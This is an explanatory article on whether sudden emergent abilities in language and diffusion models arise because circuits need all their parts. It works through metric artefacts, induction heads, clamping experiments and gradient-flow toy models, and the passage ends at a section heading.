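# Do abilities in neural networks appear suddenly because a circuit needs all its parts?

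## What the explanation says and what would count for or against it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them slightly, many thousands of times, to reduce the network's error on its training examples. A language model's average error over a large body of text falls fairly smoothly, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. A series of increasingly large models may all fail at three-digit addition until one succeeds. A single model may fail to continue a repeated pattern for thousands of training steps, then do so reliably in the next saved copy. Researchers call such abilities emergent.

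One explanation is that the ability depends on a circuit, a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out one computation, and that the parts are of little use separately. A network with most of the parts would then perform like a network with none, and performance would jump when the set was complete. The idea is attractive but somewhat imprecise, because people use it for at least four different claims, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

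### How a transformer learns, and how researchers interfere

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, at each position. Each layer adds to these vectors, and the model uses the final vector at each position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The loss, which measures error, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At each training step, the training program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Much of the argument depends on the fact that this step leaves a weight unchanged if a small change to it would not affect the loss.

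Information moves between positions only through attention heads. At each position, a head forms a query, compares it with a key at every position so far, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one, called its attention pattern. It then brings over a mixture of the contents of those positions, in proportion to the weights. Some heads learn an easily recognisable job. A previous-token head, for instance, puts nearly all its weight on the token just before. A head in the second layer works on vectors that the first layer has already changed, so two heads can operate in series. Such a pair is about the simplest circuit with more than one learned part.

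A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a public family of language models with 154 checkpoints per run: one at the start, one at each power of two up to step 512, and one every thousand steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs of each. The runs of each size differ in their seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the data order. After step 1,000, a change that appears between one checkpoint and the next may have taken anywhere from one step to a thousand.

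A researcher can ablate, or switch off, part of a saved checkpoint, for example by setting a head's output to zero, to see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching copies internal values from one run or checkpoint into another to see whether the behaviour is copied too. Neither method changes the weights. Clamping intervenes during training: the researcher holds one part at its finished behaviour throughout, so that the network has only the remaining parts to learn. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) developed the method for transformer circuits in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, modelling it on experiments in which neuroscientists control nerve cells with light. They clamp a part's output rather than its weights, because two networks can do the same job while writing the result into different directions of the vector, and a part transplanted from one would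 not fit the rest of the other.

### Emergent in what sense, and along which axis

The term "emergent" came into wide use for differences between models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Each point in their graphs is a separate model. On a test of short sums and products, OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose well above chance at 13 billion parameters (weights). Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On a test of word meaning in context, even the largest GPT-3 and DeepMind Chinchilla models did no better than chance, and only a Google model with 540 billion parameters beat guessing. Wei and colleagues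 point out that better training data can lower the threshold for an ability.

Their definition is still in use, but the field has never agreed on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it, along with the objection that the choice of metric may produce the jump. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, survey the alternatives, including a loose usage that calls anything a model learns as a by-product of predicting text emergent. They side with Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that abruptness is irrelevant. Fluid dynamics emerges from the motion of molecules without any jump, and it counts as emergent because it predicts the system with a much shorter description. For a language model, Berti and colleagues therefore ask whether a low-dimensional circuit tracks the ability, whether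 intervening on that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the individual weights stop mattering once the circuit is known. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have never been tested against these criteria. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, require a sudden improvement in several tasks at once, when the model learns a structure in the data that those tasks share.

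The plain definition of "emergent" works better for the question of circuits. In this sense, an ability is emergent if it stays near chance over a range of training or model size and then improves sharply. The stricter definitions would partly decide the answer in advance, because an ability without a known internal mechanism would hardly count as emergent.

The plain sense does require specifying an axis. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) lists three: training time, amount of data and model size. A jump with model size is a difference between finished models, and gives no direct information on how any of them learned. A jump with training time happens within one model. Baherwani and colleagues study training time. They count an ability as present once the model's most likely next token is the right one, and date its arrival to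 the midpoint between the first checkpoint where that holds and the checkpoint before it. They also find that the ability arrives earlier, on average, in larger models, which connects the two axes. Suppose every model acquires the ability abruptly, but large models do so earlier than small ones. If all runs stop at the same step between those times, the large models will have the ability and the small ones will not. The graph against size will then show a jump that comes entirely from when each model acquired the ability in training.

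### Where the explanation came from

BIG-bench, a collection of 204 test tasks by 450 authors at 132 institutions, supplied the early hint. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), written by one of those contributors, reports that tasks drawing on knowledge or memorisation improved gradually and predictably as models grew, while tasks with multiple steps or components, or with brittle metrics, showed breakthroughs at particular sizes. The distinction between components and metrics matters because having several components is a property of the task, whereas a brittle metric is a property of how the task is marked. According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-bench paper also noted that the leaps disappeared under smoother measures with partial credit.

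In the same year, Wei and colleagues found few compelling explanations for why abilities appear suddenly. They checked on six BIG-bench tasks whether the metric could be responsible, and found that the loss improved even in small models whose accuracy had not. They still considered this explanation incomplete. Strict marking of a final answer does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance, and jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get entirely right.

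*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a copying circuit, made of heads in successive layers, that forms during a short stretch of training. This stretch is visible as a bump in the loss, which one-layer models do not show. A post of the same year, *a mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, drew a general lesson from this circuit. (Grokking is the sudden success of a network on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples.) Each of the circuit's two heads lowers the loss only if the other exists. Gradient descent finds the circuit even though, when neither head exists, nothing should push the weights towards either.

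The post's author tried a task made of uniformly random tokens with one repeated stretch, where knowing the previous token never helps by itself to predict the next, and the circuit still formed. This suggests that the circuit doesn't depend on one head forming first because it has some other use. The author prefers the explanation that crude versions of the parts exist from the start. A head that attends evenly to everything before it also passes on a little of the previous token, so it gives its partner a weak push. As one part improves, the other becomes more useful, and both pushes grow. The author marked this account as speculation. Two years later, Singh and colleagues called it a common belief, with a "presumably" before the claim that neither head helps alone, and built their clamping experiments to examine it.

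### Four readings, and a task to tell them apart

An invented task makes the differences easier to see. A network reads ten names, each followed by a different digit from 0 to 9 in shuffled order, and then sees one of the names again. A fixed code pairs each digit with a different letter, and the network must reply with the letter for that name's digit. If the repeated name is Ann, Ann was followed by 3, and the code pairs 3 with K, the correct reply is K. Two parts are enough for this task: a look-up that finds the 3 and a conversion that turns it into K.

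Write *a* for the share of cases in which the look-up finds the right digit and *b* for the share in which the conversion gives the right letter for the digit it receives. Blind guessing puts both at 0.1. If errors are independent and fall evenly on the wrong options, the share of right replies is

0.1 + (10/9) × (*a* − 0.1) × (*b* − 0.1).

A perfect look-up with a blind conversion therefore scores 0.1, exactly what guessing scores, and so does a perfect conversion with a blind look-up.

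Joint scoring is the most modest of the four readings. Both parts improve gradually, but the score rises slowly at first and then faster. As *a* and *b* rise together from 0.1 to 0.4, the score goes from 10 to 20 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent when both are at 0.7 and 100 per cent when both are at 1. Stricter marking makes this curve look more like a jump. If a pass requires ten right replies in a row, the pass rate is about 0.1 per cent with both parts at 0.7 and about 36 per cent with both at 0.95, though nothing sudden has happened inside the network. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reviews work on this multiplicative effect, in which an ability composed of smoothly improving skills looks emergent. The reading applies equally to training and to model size.

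Mutual dependence in learning uses the same product to explain how the parts are learned. By the formula, a slightly better look-up raises the score by an amount proportional to *b* − 0.1, which is close to zero at the start of training. Training follows the loss and not this score, but a better look-up does not lower the loss either while the conversion is blind. Each part therefore gets a strong signal only once the other partly works. Both barely improve during a loss plateau, a stretch in which the error hardly falls, and then rise together. The parts themselves jump, whereas under joint scoring they do not. This explanation concerns a single training run, so extending it to model size requires a further assumption, for instance that larger networks leave the plateau sooner.

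If the training text also contains single digits followed by their letters, outside any list, the conversion is useful by itself and the network learns it early. The full task stays at 10 per cent until the network also learns the look-up. This is prerequisite order, in which dependence runs one way and the ability appears when the last part is learned. With *b* at 1 the formula reduces to *a*, so the score rises exactly as abruptly as the network learns the look-up. Prerequisite order therefore explains when the jump comes but not why it is steep. A skill that is learned before another is also not always a prerequisite for it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes skills that a network learns one after another, like falling dominoes, and gives two possible causes. One skill may build on another, or the tasks may be out of balance in training.

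Minimum capacity is a claim about model size. The look-up takes two operations, one after the other. Each digit's position must first receive the name before it, and only then can the last position search for "Ann" and fetch the digit. A network with a single attention layer cannot perform the second operation after the first, so it cannot build this circuit however long it trains. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that a task with *l* sequential steps might need a depth of at least order *l*. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval problem that no transformer below a certain number of layers can solve, and its author calls this a "very strong counterargument" to the view that emergence is a product of metrics. The argument is sound for that problem, but it does not by itself extend to the abilities in Wei and colleagues'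 catalogue. A circuit that needs two or three layers cannot explain an ability that first appears at 13 billion parameters, so someone would have to identify the deeper or wider circuit that does.

### Observations that would decide

All four readings assume that the finished ability needs each of its parts and little else. Two tests can check this assumption, but they don't distinguish between the readings. If it holds, the score should fall to chance when either part is ablated in a trained network, and it should stay high when everything except the parts is switched off.

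Ablation can mislead when a part has duplicates. Singh and colleagues trained a small network with eight heads in its second layer and found that switching off any single one reduced accuracy by at most about one per cent. Yet with only the strongest of those heads left on, accuracy reached 98 per cent. Switching that head off did little harm because the other heads did the same job. A harmless ablation is therefore evidence that a part isn't needed only if its duplicates are off as well. The test of sufficiency fails if the network contains a working look-up and a working conversion but still gives wrong replies. Something else is then missing, perhaps the connection between them.

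Three other observations do separate the readings. For the invented task, they come out as follows.

| Reading | Measuring both parts in an ordinary run | Clamping one part throughout training | Patching the missing part into an earlier checkpoint | Result that would count against the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring | Both climb gradually, well ahead of the score | The other part climbs much as before | The score rises as far as the other part's present quality allows | The parts jump along with the score, or a score with partial credit jumps just as sharply |
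| Mutual dependence in learning | Both stay near the floor, then rise steeply together | The other part improves smoothly from the first step | Little gain early on, a large gain close to the jump | The plateau survives although every other part is in place |
| Prerequisite order | The conversion is complete early; the look-up rises at the jump | With the conversion clamped, the look-up starts no later, and often sooner | Adding the look-up produces the ability at once | The look-up forms first in some runs, or needs no working conversion in order to form |
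| Minimum capacity | In a model that is too small, at least one part never forms | The small model succeeds only if the clamp does the work for which it lacks room | A model that is too small has no later checkpoint to borrow from | A model of the same small size acquires the ability with longer training, other data or another seed |

Measuring a part during an ordinary run requires a progress measure, a quantity inside the model that rises before the visible ability does. For the look-up, this could be the attention weight on the right digit. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, proposed finding such quantities by reverse-engineering the finished network into its components. A gradual progress measure favours joint scoring. A steep one is ambiguous, and Singh and colleagues show why with a toy model whose output is a product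 of three learned vectors. In an ordinary run, each measure they tried for a single vector changes suddenly. When they clamp the other two vectors at their true values, the loss falls along a smooth exponential curve, so the vector was not hard to learn in itself but depended on the other two. Only clamping can show this, but a clamp may also simplify what remains to be learned. One of the clamps Singh and colleagues used kept apart two signals that the network normally has to disentangle, which made the task a bit easier.

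Patching can test whether the rest of the network was ready. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had an ability and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. If the ability then appears, the earlier checkpoint lacked only those patterns. This doesn't explain why the patterns formed so late, and it doesn't show how long the rest of the network had been ready unless much earlier checkpoints are patched too. The Pythia runs also provide evidence about minimum capacity. Some of the smaller models learned a repetition task while others of the same size, trained with a different seed, never did, so size alone cannot have stopped the ones that failed.

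All of these tests require knowing the parts. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* calls this the bottleneck, because an accurate decomposition is unlikely to be available for several abilities of interest. The same review warns that a smooth measure may be predictable without faithfully tracking the ability. After a run, it is not hard to find some quantity that rose before the jump, so a measure chosen beforehand provides much stronger evidence. In the invented task, the parts are known by construction. Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks because natural text, as they note, has no single correct attention pattern.

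## How a score that requires every part can jump while the parts improve gradually

Suppose a task has *n* parts, each of which works with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. The table gives this probability for tasks with one, five and ten parts.

| Success rate of each part | One part | Five parts | Ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
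| 60% | 60% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 70% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 32.8% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% |

With ten parts, raising every part from 50 to 80 per cent lifts the overall score from 0.1 to 11 per cent, and raising every part another 19 points lifts it to 90 per cent. The slope of the curve is *n* × *p*ⁿ⁻¹, so one more percentage point in each of the ten parts adds about 0.02 points to the overall score when *p* is 0.5, and about 6.3 points when *p* is 0.95. The curve is continuous, and on a logarithmic scale it is *n* times the curve for a single part.

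The size of this effect depends on whether the parts fail independently. If ten parts each succeed 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, the whole succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Errors that cluster on hard cases raise that figure, and if all ten parts always fail on the same occasions, the whole succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the effect disappears. If their failures never coincide, the whole can fail every time.

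### Jumps that come from the marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to argue that many reported jumps with model size come from the choice of metric. They note that a model's loss per token falls smoothly, roughly as a power of its size. The probability of the right token is e to the power of minus the loss. If a test counts an answer as correct only when all *L* tokens are right, the expected score is that probability to the power *L*. They acknowledge in a footnote that tokens are not independent, but argue that the formula matches the published curves well enough.

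In a hypothetical series of models, the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in size, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of a correct token rises from 20 per cent to 45, 67, 82 and 90, while the probability of five correct tokens in a row rises from 0.03 per cent to 1.8, 14, 37 and 61. On a test of 100 questions that each require five correct tokens, the smallest model will almost certainly score zero and appear to lack the ability completely. Schaeffer and colleagues name two causes of apparent jumps besides the metric: too few test questions to register a small success rate, and too few large models to fill in the upper part of the curve.

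"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of score can make gradual improvement look sudden. It used four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and two tasks for which other researchers had claimed emergence: multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits and every digit had to be right, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. Accuracy itself also improved more smoothly when measured on more test questions, which showed that all the models did better than chance. It fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if the chance of a fully correct answer is the product of the chances of getting each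 token right.

Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-bench results for models they could not query. To measure how abruptly performance rose, they divided the total rise across model sizes by the typical step from one size to the next. At most five of 39 metrics ever produced a high ratio, whatever the task or model family. In a separate list annotated by hand by Wei, more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics: exact match, and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. Berti and colleagues deny that the abilities "evaporate", and call the cut-off of 100 for a high ratio notably stringent. The 92 per cent figure doesn't depend on that cut-off, but it is weaker evidence if most tasks use those two metrics anyway. In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on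 which Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grade and found that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which for a two-way choice is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the right option.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. In another experiment, transformers improved steadily at classifying single handwritten characters, but their scores seemed to jump when a group of characters counted as correct only if every character in it was right.

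Only some of this evidence concerns scores that multiply across parts. The reconstruction cut-off and the multiple-choice grade are thresholds, which can turn gradual progress into a jump even if the task has a single part. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the general case as the probability that a continuous hidden score exceeds a fixed value. It recommends that researchers look for a continuous score, and for internal measures that change early, before claiming emergence.

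### Whether a real ability has appeared

The joint-scoring reading of the circuit explanation uses the same formula and also doesn't require a sudden change inside the network. The disagreement is over what counts as an ability. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that error per token describes the model and that exact match distorts it. A defender of joint scoring can reply that a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. If the task requires every part, the all-or-nothing score measures the ability, and the number of right digits measures something less useful.

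Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that there is no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Hidenori Tanaka, who worked on a rival account, answered in NTT Research's *AI Learning Curves and Neural Network Training* that the story is not so simple, because intelligent tasks have building blocks. To understand quantum mechanics, for example, a student needs linear algebra and classical mechanics. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the related objection that a smooth alternative metric does not explain the sudden rise in exact match, which is the figure people care about.

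Whether the task itself requires every part to be correct, or only the scoring does, varies from case to case. Handwritten characters don't naturally come in groups of three, so the jump in that example comes from the scoring. But when one wrong symbol makes a computer program fail, the correct symbols are of no use to its user, so the task itself requires every part. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this, saying that language models may have emergent abilities and that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

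Neither side's case provides much evidence about circuits as it stands. The factors in Schaeffer and colleagues' formula correspond to output tokens, and a model may use the same internal circuit for every digit of a sum, so five digits need not mean five components. To support the circuit explanation, the factors would have to correspond to distinct things that the network learns.

### Two checks on multi-step tasks

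Reasoning steps are more like distinct parts than digits are. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on problems whose intermediate steps can be marked separately. A straight line fitted to the smaller models, excluding the five best performers, predicted how well the larger ones would do at every intermediate step. It failed only at the last step, which in one set of problems was a simple division. Division is hardly an emergent ability, so the paper suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps. This is plausible, but accumulating errors should make the fit worsen gradually from step to step rather than fail only at the last.

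Hu and colleagues measured all-or-nothing scores more precisely by letting a model answer the same question up to 100,000 times, until it passed, and estimating its success rate from the number of attempts. Small models that score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, which rose steadily with size. The researchers used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a model with 2.4 billion would pass 5.987 per cent of attempts at a set of programming problems. The true figure was 5.990 per cent. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly on a coarse test even when its all-or-nothing score is predictable.

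For such tasks, the success rate follows exp(−*cN*^−α), where *N* is model size and *c* and α are constants. The negative logarithm of the success rate is then *cN*^−α, which is a straight line on log-log axes. Hu and colleagues considered tasks with several steps that each obey this law. The steps' success rates multiply, so their negative logarithms add. Steps with a large α soon become negligible in that sum, leaving the step that improves most slowly, so the line flattens and growth slows. On five of eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, they found that the line got steeper instead.

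A product of steps that follow the law can't produce that curve. Hu and colleagues propose that a model contains several circuits for the same task, any one of which is enough, and that a faster-improving circuit overtakes a slower one as models grow. This is nearly the reverse of the explanation that an ability needs every part. Two circuits fit the data better than one, but they also add adjustable constants, and Hu and colleagues call their own validation superficial. Each task had only 20 questions. The theorem also doesn't rule out that a product of steps could produce the curve if the individual steps accelerate.

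### Shape, colour and size

Tanaka's rival account comes from *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), in which Okawa, Lubana and colleagues followed distinct parts through training. They used diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Each of their 5,000 training images shows one object, which is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The model receives each image with a code for these three properties. Later, it has to draw an object to match a code.

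Okawa and colleagues trained the model on four of the eight combinations, a large red circle and three objects that each differ from it in one property (a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small red circle). The paper lists the small circle as blue, but this is inconsistent with the distances it gives and its remark that red was the majority colour. Of the four unseen combinations, the small blue triangle differs from the nearest training combination in two properties and the others differ in one. At every epoch, or pass through the training data, the researchers generated 50 images per combination and used three simple classifiers to identify shape, colour and size.

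By the fourth epoch the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth it drew most objects in red. It produced blue around epoch 20 for unseen combinations one property away from a training combination, and around epoch 40 for the small blue triangle. A score for that triangle that added up separate credit for each property rose smoothly, while the product of the three accuracies stayed low and then jumped. Okawa and colleagues regard the additive curve as misleading, "deceptively suggesting smooth progress". Schaeffer and colleagues judged a very similar pair of curves the opposite way.

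In further tests with background colour as a fourth property, the model again learned nearer combinations before more distant ones. The order mostly held for photographs of faces that varied in gender, smile and hair colour, but the model learned one unseen combination before the training classes. Okawa and colleagues attribute this exception to a gender imbalance in the data.

They define accuracy as a product, so the multiplication is not a finding. In the main text they multiply the probabilities from the three classifiers, and in the appendix they count the images with all three properties right. This definition is reasonable for a request such as "small blue triangle", but it means that no result could have shown the abilities combining in any other way. The experiment does establish that colour was learned last and held back overall accuracy.

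The product also does not account for the steepness. Suppose shape and size are right 95 per cent of the time and colour 10 per cent. The product is 9 per cent and the average is 67 per cent. If colour then rises to 95 per cent, the product gains 77 points and the average only 28, but colour itself gains 85. The whole is no steeper than its last part, as under prerequisite order. A follow-up, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), suggests that such parts may not improve gradually. It plots each concept on its own axis during training and finds a sharp turn where the model stops reproducing memorised concepts and starts to generalise. A turn in such a plot is a change of direction and not necessarily of speed, so it does not settle whether the parts improve gradually.

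### Waiting for the last of several abilities

Okawa and colleagues add a small mathematical model. There are *n* basic abilities, and at each training step the network learns any one it still lacks with probability *p*. The probability that a given ability is still missing after *t* steps is (1 − *p*)^*t*, so the probability that the network has it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. If the abilities are independent and the network never loses one, the probability that it has them all is

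P = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*.

To find the waiting time until P reaches some chosen level P\*, take the *n*th root of both sides, isolate (1 − *p*)^*t* and take logarithms. This gives

*t*\* = log(1 − P\*^(1/*n*)) / log(1 − *p*), rounded up to a whole step.

With *p* at 1 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Number of abilities | P after 100 steps | P after 200 steps | P after 300 steps | Steps until P reaches 50% |
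|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 87% | 95% | 69 |
| 5 | 10% | 49% | 78% | 204 |
| 10 | 1% | 24% | 60% | 270 |

The waiting time grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and a hundred abilities take 496 steps. Okawa and colleagues conclude that if a network keeps training, its number of abilities will eventually rise sharply, because each new basic ability completes many combinations.

They also describe the curves for larger *n* as much sharper, but this is true only relative to the time before the rise. With one ability, P climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in about 220 steps. With ten, it takes about 300. The ten-ability curve gains roughly 0.4 percentage points per step at its steepest, compared with 1 point at the start of the single-ability curve. Requiring more parts adds a long flat stretch before the rise and makes the rise itself slower, though it looks abrupt on a logarithmic time axis.

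P is also a probability across many imagined training runs. In any single run of this model, each ability switches from absent to present in one step, and the whole appears in one step when the last of them does. The curve is smooth because it averages over runs. The model therefore assumes that every part appears suddenly rather than improving gradually, and it does not explain why.

Okawa and colleagues' own experiments are evidence that the parts are not independent. One network could draw blue for other unseen combinations at epoch 20 but needed until epoch 40 to draw the small triangle in blue. That delay should not have occurred if "make it blue" were a separate ability, so the colour part evidently depended on what else the code specified. In another experiment, every small object in the training set was a triangle. The model learned size and shape as one thing and drew small triangles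 where it should have drawn small circles.

The assumption of no forgetting is also doubtful. When Okawa and colleagues tried to repair that model by training it further on some of the missing combinations, the new concepts overwrote old ones. Forgetting is perhaps unsurprising when the training set changes, but *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) derives a related result for an ordinary run. In a simplified version of the same kind of task, the error on test combinations does not fall monotonically early in training. Experiments with a diffusion model confirmed the theory's new predictions.

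### Combinations of skills in language

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, do not assume that errors are independent. They imagine a long list of skills and a huge collection of short texts. Each text requires *k* skills drawn at random from the list, and multiple-choice questions test whether the model understands the text. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on texts that require that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on texts that require all of them. If the model gets a text wrong, the error counts against every skill the text requires, even if the model failed at only one of them. They use this strict rule to avoid having to define what a skill is or how two skills combine.

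To connect the theory to real models, the paper also assumes that the error on the questions closely tracks the model's excess loss, the part of its loss that better prediction could remove, and that this excess falls with scale according to the published scaling laws. The main result is that if scaling halves the excess loss, the guaranteed competence at pairs of skills after scaling equals the guarantee for single skills before it. Cutting the excess to a quarter does the same for groups of four.

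The proof joins texts in pairs. If a model errs on a share θ of texts, at most 2θ of the pairs contain an error. Halving the loss brings this bound back to θ. Each joined pair requires 2*k* randomly drawn skills, which can be treated as *k* random pairs of skills, so the theorem about single skills also applies to pairs of skills. The arithmetic at the start of this section behaves the same way near the top of the table, where five parts at 95 per cent and ten parts at 97.5 per cent both give about 77 or 78 per cent for the whole.

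Arora and Goyal estimate that a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves the excess loss. If a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at each of 10,000 skills, one trained on 10 trillion should be good at most groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² such groups, so the model can't have seen more than a tiny fraction of them. In lecture slides, Arora (2024) reports that GPT-4 often succeeded when asked to write a text on a random topic using five random skills, although the training data were unlikely to contain that combination.

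The theory explains less than this suggests, because it assumes that the loss on new text keeps falling. New text is full of unseen combinations of skills, so that assumption already includes much of the surprising generalisation. The theory also doesn't describe circuits or training, and it doesn't predict a jump. Arora and Goyal say that most tasks improve gradually with scale, and they prefer the term "slow emergence". In their theory, combinations of skills improve later than single skills, with a lag that grows with the logarithm of the number of skills combined.

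A different assumption about how skills combine does produce a threshold. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as points and randomly links pairs that the model can compose. In such random networks, a large connected cluster forms only once the average point has more than one link. The cluster contains 58 per cent of the points at an average of 1.5 links, and 80 per cent at two. It can therefore appear quite suddenly while the number of links grows steadily. For a task that mixes skills of several levels, the paper averages several of these threshold curves, which makes the transition smoother.

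### A jump in a single prediction

Joint scoring is least able to explain a jump when the measure is the loss on a single token. Only one output is scored, and the loss responds to every change in that token's probability, so there is no cut-off to cross. The contributions of internal parts may still multiply, as in the name-and-letter task described earlier, but with two parts this bends the loss curve only slightly. Suppose the model's probability for the right letter equals its success rate. As both parts improve from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.7 and 1, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61, 0.69 and 0, which is close to a straight line. Ten internal parts would bend the curve more, but most of the fall would still be spread over the last quarter of their improvement.

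Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also occur in continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples within single training runs. If an ability depends on two or three parts and the loss on one token drops sharply within a small fraction of a run, at least one of those parts must have improved suddenly.

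## Why parts that are useful only together are learned slowly at first and then quickly

If the parts of a circuit depend on each other during learning, that can explain why a part would itself improve suddenly, which joint scoring cannot explain. A few lines of algebra show how.

### A product of learned numbers

Suppose a circuit has *n* parts, and describe the quality of each by a single number, from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, where 0 is useless and 1 is finished. The network's output is the product of these numbers, P, and the correct output is 1. The loss is

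L = ½ × (1 − *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)².

A small change in *x*₁ changes the product in proportion to all the other parts multiplied together. The gradient for *x*₁ is therefore −(1 − P) × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ, and training moves *x*₁ the opposite way. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, this gives

d*x*₁/d*t* = (1 − P) × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ,

and the same rule holds for every other part. The factor 1 − P is the remaining error, which is close to 1 for most of the run. The rest is the training signal, and it is tiny while the other parts are poor. If three parts are all at 0.01, each improves at a rate of 0.0001. If two or more parts were at exactly zero, no part would ever move. The explanation therefore needs crude versions of the parts to exist from the start, as the author of the grokking analysis had guessed for the copying circuit.

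Parts that start equal stay equal because they all follow the same rule. Their common value *x* satisfies d*x*/d*t* = *x*ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − *x*ⁿ). The time until the product reaches one half is the integral of 1/(*x*ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − *x*ⁿ)) from the starting value to the *n*th root of one half. For a starting value of 0.01, the times for the four smallest values of *n* are as follows.

- One part: the integral is ln(0.99/0.5), or 0.7.
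- Two parts: the product follows dP/d*t* = 2P(1 − P), the equation of an S-shaped curve, and takes ½ × ln(9,999), or 4.6.
- Three parts: the integrand splits into 1/*x*² and *x*/(1 − *x*³). The 1/*x*² term contributes 100 − 1.26 and the other adds 0.41, for a total of 99.
- Four parts: the integrand splits into 1/*x*³ and *x*/(1 − *x*⁴), which contribute 4,999.3 and 0.4, for a total of about 5,000.

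| Number of parts | Time until P is 1% | Time until P is 50% | Time until P is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 95.4 | 99.1 | 100.8 |
| 4 | 4,995.1 | 4,999.7 | 5,001.0 |

Adding parts makes the plateau far longer but the rise only slightly longer, so the rise looks sudden by comparison. The rise from 1 to 99 per cent takes 4.6 units of time with one or two parts, 5.4 with three and 5.9 with four.

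The wait also depends on the starting values. If every part starts at 0.001 instead of 0.01, the time to reach one half stays at 0.7 for one part but rises from 4.6 to 6.9 for two parts, from 99 to 999 for three, and from 5,000 to 500,000 for four.

The parts improve during the plateau. With three of them, *x* is close to 1/(100 − *t*) until near the end, so each part reaches 0.02 at time 50 and 0.1 at time 90. By then each part is ten times its starting value, but the loss has fallen by only 0.2 per cent. Measuring a single part would show progress long before the loss did, but the part's curve would also be steep at the end.

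Holding one of the three parts at 1 throughout reduces the loss to ½ × (1 − *x*₁ × *x*₂)², the two-part loss, and shortens the wait from 99 to 4.6. Even holding a part at half its finished value shortens the wait to 9.9. With two parts held at 1, the remaining one improves from the start along a smooth exponential curve. Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments test this prediction in a transformer.

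### Whether one part comes last

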